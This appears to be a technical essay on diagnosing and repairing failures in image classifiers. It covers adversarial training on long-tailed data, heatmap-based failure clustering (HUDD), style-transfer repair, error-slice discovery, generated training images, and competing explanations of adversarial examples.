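An average loss of eight points can include a much larger loss in one class. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial training on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images. Their version of CIFAR-10 has 50 times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. They report accuracy for all ten classes and for the eight rarest.

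One of the methods they tested, AWP, adds small perturbations to the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Its clean accuracy was 59.66% across all classes and 50.17% on the eight rarest, so the two most common classes must have averaged about 98%. Ordinary training on such data also favours common classes, so without an ordinarily trained network for comparison, we can't tell whether adversarial training caused the difference. Zhang, Guo and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes this bias worse, because a network biased towards common classes also produces biased adversarial examples.

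Their remedy, RobustLT, gives rare classes a larger perturbation budget. If class $y$ makes up a share $P(y)$ of the data, and the most common class has $K_y$ times as many images, its budget is

$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha\, \frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\;\epsilon$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the budgets differ, and their average over the training images is always $\epsilon$. If two classes make up 90% and 10% of the data, $\epsilon$ is 8/255 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the common class gets a budget of 7.2/255 and the rare class gets 15.2/255. Training has to give every image within a training image's budget the same label as that image, so the rare class's larger budget pushes the decision boundary toward the common class. RobustLT also raises the budgets gradually from zero early in training to keep the induced distribution from changing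 too quickly.

RobustLT raised AWP's clean accuracy across all ten classes from 59.66% to 65.22%, and that of plain PGD training from 58.25% to 61.59%. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, it raised plain PGD training's robust accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes from 13.28% to 16.32%. These results can be attributed to the changed distribution because the method changes only the perturbations. They show that the choice of perturbation budgets affects how accuracy differs between classes, but they don't show how much of the original difference came from adversarial training.

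For a repair, the larger budgets also raise the risk that the altered images of a rare class no longer fit their labels.

### Natural shifts and corruptions

Moayeri and colleagues also used two datasets to test their networks under changed conditions. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions added. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and networks trained on ImageNet typically lose 40–45% of their accuracy on it.

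Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on the changed images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. For ImageNet-C, this ratio was roughly the same for all networks. An adversarially trained network that loses a tenth of its accuracy on ordinary images would therefore also lose about a tenth of its accuracy on corrupted ones. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average across corruptions, despite the large losses in fog, so the effect seems to depend on the dataset and the corruption.

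On ObjectNet, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the networks' greater reliance on backgrounds, which are less useful in ObjectNet. That explanation fits the ImageNet-9 results, but ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation, and any of these changes could be responsible. Less accurate networks may also lose a larger share of their accuracy on difficult photographs, however they were trained. A comparison with ordinary networks of equally low ImageNet accuracy would help test this.

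A repairer also needs to know whether collecting more photographs would help more than adversarial training for the same effort. Moayeri and colleagues compared adversarial training only with ordinary training on the same ImageNet pictures, so their results don't show which helps more. A direct test would train one copy of the failing network on attacked images and another on additional photographs, then compare both on pictures from new places. A third copy could also be trained on attacked versions of the additional photographs, since extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy in the self-training results on CIFAR-10.

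## Repairing a network by adding natural images

Repairing a network with natural images takes seven steps:

1. Run the network on labelled test images and collect its failures.
2. Group the failures by likely cause.
3. Gather a large pool of new images and pick out those that resemble each group.
4. Label the chosen images.
5. Balance the groups, so that a rare cause gets as much training as a common one.
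6. Retrain from the existing weights on the original training set plus the new images.
7. Test the repaired network on the failures and on everything else.

Doing steps 2 and 3 by hand is slow, because someone has to look through thousands of failures for patterns and then search for similar images. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, automated both steps in a tool called HUDD. They worked with IEE, a company that makes sensors for cars, and tried the tool on six networks. One of these, which classifies a driver's eye as open or closed, got 506 of 4,232 test images wrong.

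### Grouping failures by relevance heatmaps

Two images can fail for the same reason without looking alike. A pupil hidden under the eyelid causes the same error in bright and dim light, though the pixels are very different. HUDD therefore compares failing images by their heatmaps, which are tables showing how much each neuron in the inner layers contributed to the network's answer.

The method for this is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of the label that the network chose, divides that score among the neurons of the layer before, and continues backwards. Suppose neuron $i$ has an output $a_i$, and its connection to neuron $l$ in the next layer has weight $w_{il}$. Counting only positive weights, written $w^+$, the relevance of neuron $i$ is

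$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{a_i w_{il}^+}{\sum_j a_j w_{jl}^+}\, R_l$$

If a neuron with relevance 0.8 receives outputs of 3 and 1 from two neurons, both through weights of 0.5, those neurons contribute 1.5 and 0.5. The neuron that contributes 1.5 gets three quarters of the relevance, 0.6, and the other gets 0.2.

HUDD rescales the heatmaps of a layer to run from 0 to 1. The distance between images $a$ and $b$ is then the straight-line distance between their heatmaps:

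$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big(H^a_{ij} - H^b_{ij}\big)^2}$$

Five of the six networks follow the AlexNet design, whose eighth layer gives a heatmap with 169 × 256 entries, so this sum has 43,264 terms.

Hierarchical clustering builds the groups by starting with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters, measured as the sum of squared distances from each image to its cluster's mean. If three images lie at positions 1, 2 and 10 on a line, the program first merges the images at 1 and 2, because this adds only 0.5 to the sum, while merging those at 2 and 10 would add 32.

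Merging would eventually leave only one cluster, so HUDD needs a point at which to stop. It calculates the average distance between images in the same cluster, giving large clusters more weight, and looks for the point where having more clusters no longer reduces that distance much. HUDD does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. For the eye-closure network, this produced 14 clusters.

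### From clusters to new training images

The engineer now supplies a pool of unlabelled images. HUDD computes their heatmaps and matches each image to the cluster containing the nearest failure. But every image is nearest to some cluster, even if the network classifies it correctly, so the program needs a limit. For a test set of $N$ images, an accuracy of $\text{acc}$ and a total of $|C|$ failures, the number of new images for cluster $C_i$ is

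$$U_i = s \cdot N \cdot (1-\text{acc}) \cdot \frac{|C_i|}{|C|}$$

The selection factor $s$ depends on how many images the engineer can label. Since $N(1-\text{acc})$ is the number of failures, the formula reduces to $s|C_i|$. Fahmy and colleagues set $s$ to 0.3, so a cluster of 40 failures gets 12 new images. The closest images go in first, and once a cluster is full, any further image goes to its next nearest cluster.

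For the eye-closure network, HUDD picked 160 images from a pool of 4,103. With real photographs, an engineer would have to label only those 160. (These came from a simulator, which supplies the labels itself.)

Under this rule, large clusters still get more images than small ones. HUDD then resamples, copying randomly chosen images until every cluster is as big as the biggest. This turned the 160 images into 336, or 24 for each of the 14 clusters. Fahmy and colleagues then continued training from the existing weights on these 336 images and the original 1,704. They kept the original images so that the network would not lose accuracy where it already did well.

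### The causes behind the clusters

The clusters also help an engineer understand the failures. IEE's gaze network, which sorts the direction of a driver's gaze into eight classes, failed on 5,371 test images. These failures were grouped into 16 clusters, so an engineer who inspects five images from each cluster sees only 80. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two classes. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the network had no label for.

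More images would not fix that last failure, because none of the eight labels is correct for an eye that looks straight ahead. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) separates the causes of failure by whether retraining can help. It can help with borderline cases and with situations missing from the training set, such as a face turned left with the eyes looking right. A missing label requires a change to the network's outputs, and an impossible face requires a better simulator.

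Fahmy and colleagues tested the clusters of three networks against the simulator settings behind each image. They first listed settings likely to cause errors, such as a gaze on the border between two classes or a head turned as far as it can go. A cluster passed if one of these settings had at least 50% less variance within the cluster than among all failures, and if its average was close to a risky value. By this test, 13 of 15 gaze clusters had a plausible cause, as did 8 of 14 eye-closure clusters and 15 of 17 head-pose clusters. (The count of 15 gaze clusters conflicts with the 16 listed elsewhere in the same paper.)

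They inspected the other ten by eye and found a common feature in these too. Some showed narrow eyes or pupils partly covered by the eyelid, which the simulator settings could not capture. Two head-pose clusters showed white teeth, which no training image showed.

The test is fairly lenient. For gaze direction, "close" means within a quarter of the distance between two borders, so half of all possible directions qualify. A shared feature is also only a possible cause of the network's errors. The faces with visible teeth also have open mouths, and either feature could be causing the errors. Rendering the same faces with the teeth darkened would help show which one is.

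### Retraining results on six networks

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two simpler methods that label the same number of images but choose them at random from the pool. One method keeps only the images that the network gets wrong, and the other keeps all of them. Both copy images until they have as many as HUDD, then train on these together with the original training set. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs.

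| Network | Images | Before | HUDD | Random, failures only | Random, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Simulator | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.77% | 95.80% |
| Eye closure | Simulator | 88.03% | 94.41% | 91.65% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | Simulator | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 66.30% |
| Face landmarks | Simulator | 44.99% | 75.23% | 72.02% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | Photographs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.63% | 92.73% |
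| Eyeglasses | Photographs | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.63% | 96.67% |

HUDD did best on every network, but most of the improvement came from adding new images, however they were chosen. Random images raised head-pose accuracy by 22 points, and HUDD raised it by 24. The head-pose and landmark networks had been trained on only six simulated faces, and the new pool contained two more, so almost any images from it were likely to help.

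HUDD's advantage was clearest for eye closure, where each of its ten runs beat every run of both baselines. For face landmarks and eyeglasses, a HUDD run beat a run that used all the random images only about 60% of the time. HUDD's lead over the better baseline was smallest on the two networks that used real photographs, at 0.30 and 0.37 points.

On the gaze network, both baselines reduced accuracy. HUDD raised it by 0.28 percentage points, or about 370 fewer errors among 132,630 test images. This is a net figure, so the repaired network may also get some images wrong that the original got right.

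The comparison also favours HUDD because HUDD picks new images for their similarity to failures in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues measured accuracy on that same set. The baselines did not use the test set to choose their images. Some of HUDD's lead might disappear on fresh images, so anyone repairing a network should keep a separate set for the final test.

Adversarial training was not among the baselines, so these results can't show which kind of repair works better.

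### Other ways to group failures

HUDD's grouping may not be the best available. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 combinations of techniques on six networks. To know the true cause of each failure, they took images that a network classified correctly and made it fail by adding noise, blur or darkness, shrinking the image, or inserting something such as a face mask or a hand.

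They measured purity, the largest share of images in a cluster that have the same cause. Combinations that used heatmaps or an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and rebuild them) had a median purity of 65%. Those that described each image with the internal activations of a network already trained on ImageNet had a median of 80%. The best combination, which reached 94.9%, described images with a pretrained ResNet-50, reduced each description to a few numbers with UMAP, which keeps similar images close together, and then grouped them with DBSCAN. DBSCAN treats crowded regions as clusters and leaves isolated images out, so it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

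Attaoui and colleagues think heatmaps did worse because they can't capture a cause that affects every pixel. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output. Two blurred faces can end up in different clusters if the network responded to the mouth in one and the eyes in the other. However, for four of the six networks, noise, blur, darkness and shrinking were the only causes tested. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a known weakness of heatmaps, and the ranking could differ for local causes such as visible teeth.

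Rare causes were harder to isolate. Purity dropped quickly when a cause made up less than 18% of the failing images, the median share in this experiment, although Attaoui and colleagues consider the best combinations reliable even for causes below 10%. This matters for a repair because a rare cause in a mixed cluster gets few new images of its own.

Pretrained features with UMAP and DBSCAN are probably the better starting point. They also don't require access to the failing network's inner layers.

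### What added natural images do to the training distribution

Suppose kind $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the original data, and images of that kind follow the distribution $P_k$. The training distribution is then

$$P = \sum_k \pi_k P_k$$

Ideally, adding natural images changes the shares but leaves each $P_k$ unchanged. For example, half-hidden cars become more common but still look like half-hidden cars, and their labels are as reliable as any others. The limit on divergence for mixtures also applies. In the eye-closure repair, added images made up 16.5% of the training set, so the divergence from the original data to the mixture was at most 0.18 nats.

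Changing the share of each kind of image in the training data can still cause errors. A dark shape at the roadside might be a post 19 times out of 20 and a cyclist once. A network that has learned these odds will classify the shape as a post. If a repairer makes such cyclists 20 times as common in the training data, the odds there become 20 to 19 in favour of a cyclist, and the network will classify the shape as a cyclist, although the odds on the road haven't changed. This may be worth it if missing a cyclist is much worse than braking for a post, but every post the network now misclassifies is a regression.

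Resampling adds a second distortion, because copies make a kind more common without making it more varied. Copying an image eight times has the same effect as multiplying its loss by eight. Suppose one cluster has 24 new images and another has three, which HUDD copies up to 24. A standard measure of how much information weighted examples carry is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

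where $v_i$ is the number of times image $i$ appears. Here it is $48^2/216$, or about 11, although the engineer labelled 27 images. If the three copied images all show the same driver, that driver's face becomes a spurious feature, and the network may memorise the face without learning the cause of the failure.

Heavy resampling may also partly explain why, on five of the six networks in HUDD's results, training only on the random images that the network got wrong was slightly worse than training on all the random images. There were few such failures, so the program had to copy them more often. On the gaze network, about 156 failures filled 4,192 places, so each appeared roughly 27 times. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when all 1,615 random images filled those places and each appeared only 2.6 times on average.

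A network that trains mostly on its failures can also forget what it learned from other images, because the new training overwrites it. AdaVision, for example, retrieves images that a network gets wrong and fine-tunes the network on them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *SafeFix* that this can make the network worse on images it used to handle well. Keeping the original training set, as HUDD does, is the obvious protection. It also makes sense to limit the number of copies and to spend more of the labelling budget on the small clusters.

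### Copying the style of a few failures

Sometimes a repairer has a few hundred failures and no pool of images to search for more. Yu and colleagues designed DeepRepair for this situation. It uses style transfer, in which a separate program redraws one image with the colours and textures of another. For example, a clear training photograph of a dog, redrawn in the style of a foggy failure, becomes a foggy photograph of a dog and keeps its label.

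DeepRepair first sorts the failures into five clusters and gives each cluster an equal share of the redrawing. Within a cluster, it very slightly favours images near the centre. In a cluster of 200 images, one twice as far from the centre as average is only about half a percent less likely to be chosen. The clusters therefore mainly stop one common kind of failure from crowding out the others, as HUDD's resampling does.

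The program then applies a few random changes, such as rotating or shifting the picture, and blends the results with the original. It makes two such versions, $x'$ and $x''$, of each training image $x$ and minimises

$$L(f_w(x), y) + \lambda\, \text{JS}\big(f_w(x), f_w(x'), f_w(x'')\big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) measures how much the three outputs differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The loss has the same structure as TRADES, but it does not use an attack to search for the worst alteration.

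Yu and colleagues tested this on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, with fifteen types of simulated corruption. For each type, they gave the program 1,000 images that the original network had got wrong and measured accuracy on the rest of the images it had got wrong. After the repair, the simplest network, AllConvNet, got between 35% and 69% of these right, depending on the corruption. The range was 57% to 73% for DenseNet and 62% to 80% for WideResNet. Accuracy on clean images rose for DenseNet and WideResNet and didn't fall for AllConvNet.

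The closest competitor was AugMix, which uses the same blending and loss but no style transfer. DeepRepair beat it on all fifteen corruptions with AllConvNet, and on all except pixelation with DenseNet. With WideResNet, AugMix did better on at least eight. On images with reduced contrast, for example, AugMix reached 69.7% and DeepRepair 64.5%. WideResNet, the stronger network, apparently gained enough from general alterations that copying the particular style added little. AugMix also avoids the slow style transfer step, so it is worth trying first on a strong network.

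Style transfer suits blur, noise and weather because these affect the look of the whole picture. Style transfer doesn't change the content, so it can't place a car behind a wall or turn a driver's head. Real fog or snow may also be harder to copy than simulated fog or snow.

### Finding rare groups

If the failure depends on what the picture shows, the repairer needs a description of the failing group that can guide a search. Recent research calls such a group an error slice. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, uses written reports and patient data as well as pixels to find them. It treats an attribute as a source of error if, among images with the same label $y$, the error rate $e$ is much higher with the attribute than without it:

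$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

Comparing images with the same label helps avoid attributing errors to the wrong cause. If portable X-ray machines produce most of the images of one hard-to-recognise disease, a comparison across all images could make the machines appear to cause errors that come from the disease.

Sometimes the images needed are already in a large dataset. *GH-ESD* (2025) reports that an object detector often failed on bicycles partly hidden by a person. The method scored the images in COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects, by how well they matched this description, and gave the matching ones more weight during fine-tuning. The detector then found bicycles significantly better than one fine-tuned on all COCO images with bicycles. The problem resembles that of Fujitsu's half-hidden cars, and the result suggests that a precise description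 can be more useful than a larger number of general examples. However, weighting has the same drawback as copying if only a few images match.

Other tools search the web for natural images. According to Xu and colleagues, AdaVision retrieves images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, and HiBug2 uses image search engines. Web photographs can differ from the repairer's own data in lighting, framing and camera, and a network could learn those differences.

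*CB-SLICE* (2026) describes failing groups using concepts that people can name, which it takes from a network that predicts such concepts before it predicts the label. It does not include a repair, and leaves using those groups to improve the network for future work.

### Generating images and checking them

Xu and colleagues generate the missing images from real training images, using Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a much broader collection than the failing network's own data. One of their tasks is to decide whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. They first use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to list attributes such as hair colour or expression. A group of images sharing an attribute is a target if it makes up less than 5% of the validation images and the network's accuracy on it is at least one percentage point below the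 overall figure. For one network, the targets were red hair, brown skin and a sad expression.

The generator then redraws ordinary training photographs with the target attributes. It follows each photograph's outlines, so that pose and face shape stay similar, and the new image keeps the original label. The generator may fail to make the requested change, or it may change something the label depends on, such as the lips. A vision-language model therefore checks whether each new image has the requested attribute and whether the label still fits. Between 70% and 80% of the images pass.

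Adding 1,000 images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.68% to 91.69%. Accuracy was 90.93% when the added images were generated from written descriptions alone, and 91.35% when they were generated from real photographs but not checked, so the photographs contributed more than the check did. With 5,000 added images, the check raised accuracy by only 0.06 points. One of the two checking models was right only about 80% of the time on expressions.

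Improvements within the target groups looked larger. In a second task with ten kinds of object, 100 added images raised accuracy on pink objects from 69.90% to 74.76% and on fabric objects from 65.85% to 75.61%. But these groups are small, and the percentages are consistent with the network getting five more right out of 103 pink objects and four more right out of 41 fabric objects. Xu and colleagues also used the same validation images to find the groups and to measure the repair, which makes improvement more likely to appear by chance. They trained every network from random weights, so the results don't show how well generated images work for fine-tuning.

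One experiment shows the risk of adding images of a group just because it is rare. Red hair and yellow hair were both rare in the lipstick photographs, but a CLIP network had low accuracy only on yellow hair. Adding generated images with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding images with red hair lowered accuracy on people with red hair by 0.81 points. Anyone repairing a network should therefore confirm that it performs poorly on a group before adding images of that group.

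### Labels, missing causes and attackers

HUDD reduces the number of new images that need labels, but someone must also label the test images that reveal the failures. The gaze network's test set had 132,630 images, more than twice as many as its training set. A simulator labels these images automatically. With real photographs, finding the failures could take more work than repairing them, unless users report errors as they happen.

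No grouping method can find a cause that doesn't appear among the collected failures. If the test set contains no white trailer against a bright sky, no cluster will represent one, and the program will have no basis for selecting such an image from the pool. Methods that work from a fixed list of attributes also can't describe failures outside that list, a limitation Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

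Adding natural images also gives little protection against an attacker who computes new inputs. In Raghunathan and colleagues' self-training experiment, extra images raised the ordinary network's clean accuracy but left its robust accuracy below 1%. Yu and colleagues leave changes made by an attacker to future work.

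## What adversarial examples say about the cause of a failure

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a bee, and an attack adds a faint pattern that makes the network label it a fly. The engineer now has a pattern that causes the error, but to a person it usually looks like noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that such perturbations rarely lead to an understanding of the network that a person could state. Adversarial training doesn't require that understanding, because it lowers the loss on altered images whatever caused the errors. An engineer can therefore remove the error without learning whether the network had relied on the wings, the flower or a feature people have no name for.

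Knowing the cause of a failure matters for a repair because the cause determines which other images the network will get wrong. An engineer who knows that the network fails on pictures of bees next to colourful round objects can collect such pictures and test the repaired network on them.

### When a feature counts as a cause

A feature that often appears in failing images may only accompany the real cause. To find out, someone has to change the feature, leave the rest of the image alone and see whether the network's answer changes. The effect of a feature $C$ on the error rate is

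$$\text{effect}(C) = P(\text{error} \mid \text{do}(C)) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{do}(\text{not } C))$$

where "do" means that somebody put the feature in or took it out, rather than choosing images that already had it or lacked it. Suppose a network gets 30% of images with the feature wrong and 10% of those without it. If adding the feature to images that lack it raises their error rate to 30%, the feature accounts for the whole difference. If their error rate stays at 10%, something else does.

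The test also needs a control, because any edit disturbs a picture. For example, pasting an object into a photograph covers part of it, and pasting in an unrelated object of the same size shows how much the covering affects the network's output.

If a network misclassifies an image only when an adversarial perturbation is added, the perturbation caused that failure. But this explains a single failure and doesn't show which property of ordinary images the network depends on. To be useful for repair, a diagnosis therefore needs both an intervention that works and a description that lets someone find more images of the same kind.

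### Predictive patterns that people don't see

What looks like noise to a person may still be informative to a network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations consist of patterns that really do predict the label in ordinary photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

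$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The model by Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds of feature. The attack described earlier changes the usefulness of the weak features' rescaled average from 0.95 to −0.95, but lowers the strong feature's usefulness only from 0.90 to 0.84.

To test whether real photographs contain such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10. They took each training image, such as a dog, picked a new class, such as cat, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as the new class. Then they changed the label to "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network in the ordinary way on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

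When the new class was picked at random for each image, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. Another version of the experiment used a fixed rule, under which all dogs might be relabelled as cats. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then label nearly every test dog a cat, but the network trained on this version still got 43.7% of the test images right. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random relabelling, 64.4% with the fixed rule, and 96.6% with the original data.

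The fixed rule gives better evidence than random relabelling, even though its accuracy is lower. With random relabelling, a perturbation towards "cat" may add a trace of visible cat features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh showing that a network can get a little accuracy from this alone. Under the fixed rule, the visible features point strongly to the wrong class, so a trace of the right features can hardly explain the result.

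Not every perturbation works this way. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran built adversarial examples that teach a network nothing useful about ordinary images. But the main finding has held up. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), researchers who had doubted it later replicated and extended it. The same paper describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would choose for adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. So people can pick up something from some adversarial images, although choosing from a few labels is much easier than naming the feature responsible.

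### How real the patterns are

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a meaningless pattern can also predict a label, as when an attacker plants one in the training data. They reason that a real feature should be useful to networks trained in other ways too. Following a procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, they made one dataset that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses, and another that kept only those an ordinary network uses.

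They then trained networks on both datasets, once with labels and three times without them: by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. To measure what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal activations and divided the classifier's accuracy by that of a network trained on the original images.

On a small version of ImageNet, the dataset with fragile features scored 0.645 when networks trained with labels and 0.141 when they trained by removing noise. The dataset with robust features scored 0.880 with labels and 0.861 with noise removal. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four ways of training was 0.307 for fragile features and 0.791 for robust ones.

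I don't think this finding overturns the relabelling result. A network that learns to remove noise or fill in patches does almost as well if it ignores a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label perfectly. Most repairs concern networks trained with labels, which do use such patterns. But the finding does suggest that the patterns describe very little about the objects in the pictures, so they are of little use for diagnosing a failure.

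*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a rival explanation: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. This sharing does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attack can exploit it by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the "fly" feature by 0.1, and an attack activates each by 0.05, "fly" receives a signal of 0.5 even though the image contains nothing like a fly.

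The test used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks mostly became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The toy experiments therefore intervene in both directions, which fully meets the standard above.

In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition. They measured superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits signals into separate features, could rebuild the first network's signals. The autoencoder did better on adversarially trained networks. Nobody can directly change superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis claim only that it is at least one cause of adversarial examples. The account by Ilyas and colleagues may predict the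 same result, since a network that has dropped its fragile features has fewer left to represent.

The explanations differ in what an engineer could learn from a perturbation. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a perturbation towards "fly" contains patterns that correlate with flies. If superposition is the main cause, the perturbation may instead contain features unrelated to flies that share neurons with the fly features, in which case an engineer who interpreted it perfectly would still look for the wrong pictures.

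### Searching for features with names

Casper and colleagues tried to make adversarial inputs that people can describe. Their attack uses BigGAN, a generator that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. An optimiser adjusts the generator's internal signals until it produces a patch that, pasted into photographs of one class, makes the target network answer with another. With $A(x, p)$ for photograph $x$ with patch $p$ pasted in, it minimises

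$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f_w(A(x,p)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)\big] + R(p)$$

The average runs over many photographs, positions and distortions, so the patch can't depend on the details of one picture. The penalty $R$ discourages fine, noisy patterns. It can also include terms that favour patches that look realistic but don't resemble the target class. The main experiments targeted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and each patch covered a sixteenth of the image.

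Researchers searched for patches that make a network classify bees as flies, and the patches they found contained colourful balls. This suggested that the network classifies a picture as a fly when it shows a bee together with colourful balls. To test this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's classification changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

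This copy/paste test is an intervention, since it adds the suspected feature to a natural image, and the network's answer changes as predicted. It also addresses the concern that generated patches might work through some hidden pattern rather than through the balls a person notices, because a photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern.

The examples from Casper and colleagues show that these mistakes exist, but not how common they are. For most pairs of classes, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects. They then showed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted object most increased confidence in the target class.

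From 100 generated patches, they printed the ten that had worked best on screen and photographed each next to nine objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The mean confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some combinations worked very well and others hardly at all. In the on-screen tests, pasting in a shrunken photograph of the target class produced a mean confidence of only 0.24%.

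The method needs a person to look through the patches and guess which natural object they resemble. It can find only features that the generator can produce, and patches that must meet several requirements at once take longer to find and need more screening. The search also starts from a pair of classes rather than from a failure. Someone with 200 misclassified photographs to repair would first have to work out which classes the network confused, and a feature that can make it classify bees as flies may not be what caused that error in those photographs. Still, the method can provide a description to search a pool of images with, such as "bees near colourful round objects", which a pixel-level perturbation almost never does.

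### Explaining failures with a robust network

Adversarially trained networks can help with diagnosis because their features are easier to recognise. Tsipras and colleagues observed that saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's answer, look more meaningful for these networks and agree better with what people see.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple case with two normally distributed classes, and their formula also shows a drawback of the clarity. If the classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has the gradient $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Each feature alone identifies the class 84% of the time. The gradient is (1, 10), so a saliency map would show almost only the second feature, although the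 class means are ten times further apart in the first.

Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ depends on the budget. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, the gradient becomes about (0.84, 0.73), which lies much closer to the direction in which the classes visibly differ. The map is clearer because the classifier now makes less use of the second feature, even though that feature is just as predictive as the first. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on features people can't see, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

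*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a robust network to describe another network's errors. Its tool, Barlow, passes labelled images through an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and records the values of the features in the last inner layer. For the images of one class, it picks the 20 features most closely related to whether the failing network was wrong and fits a small decision tree to them. Each branch of the tree is a rule, such as "feature 1456 is below 0.364". The engineer works out what a feature stands for by looking at the images in which it is strongest, heatmaps of where it is active, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it.

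Feature 1456 appeared to correspond to the buckle of a purse. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of purses. On images where the feature was weak, the error rate was 41.8%, and these images accounted for 64% of purse failures. From these figures, the error rate on the other purses works out to about 21%.

Collecting more images of purses without buckles may not fix the network's errors. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and purses without buckles may also differ in shape or in how people photograph them. Editing the buckle out of images of purses that the network classifies correctly would directly test whether the missing buckle causes the errors.

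People could mostly make sense of the features. In a study with 312 crowd workers, average ratings for ease and confidence were above 3 for more than 800 of 1,200 features. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each looked at two groups of errors, and ten of them could describe the features behind both. They most often suggested collecting more data as a remedy, but the study didn't test whether their remedies would work.

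Singla and colleagues asked the crowd workers which view helped most. The workers chose the heatmaps on natural images in 43% of answers, the altered images in 18% and both in 32%. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also found that natural example images help people more than feature visualisations, which are pictures computed to activate a neuron strongly. So the engineer should start with real photographs, even when a robust network is available.

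Barlow's features come from the robust network, so they describe the data but may not be the ones the failing network uses. If an ordinary network fails because of a fragile pattern that the robust network has learned to ignore, no rule can include that pattern. A result from Singla and colleagues fits this concern. They used a one-question tree to look in each class for a group with at least 20% of the errors and an error rate at least ten points above average. They found such a group in 97.7% of classes when they analysed a robust network, but in only 59.6% for an ordinary one.

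### Repairs that begin with a diagnosis

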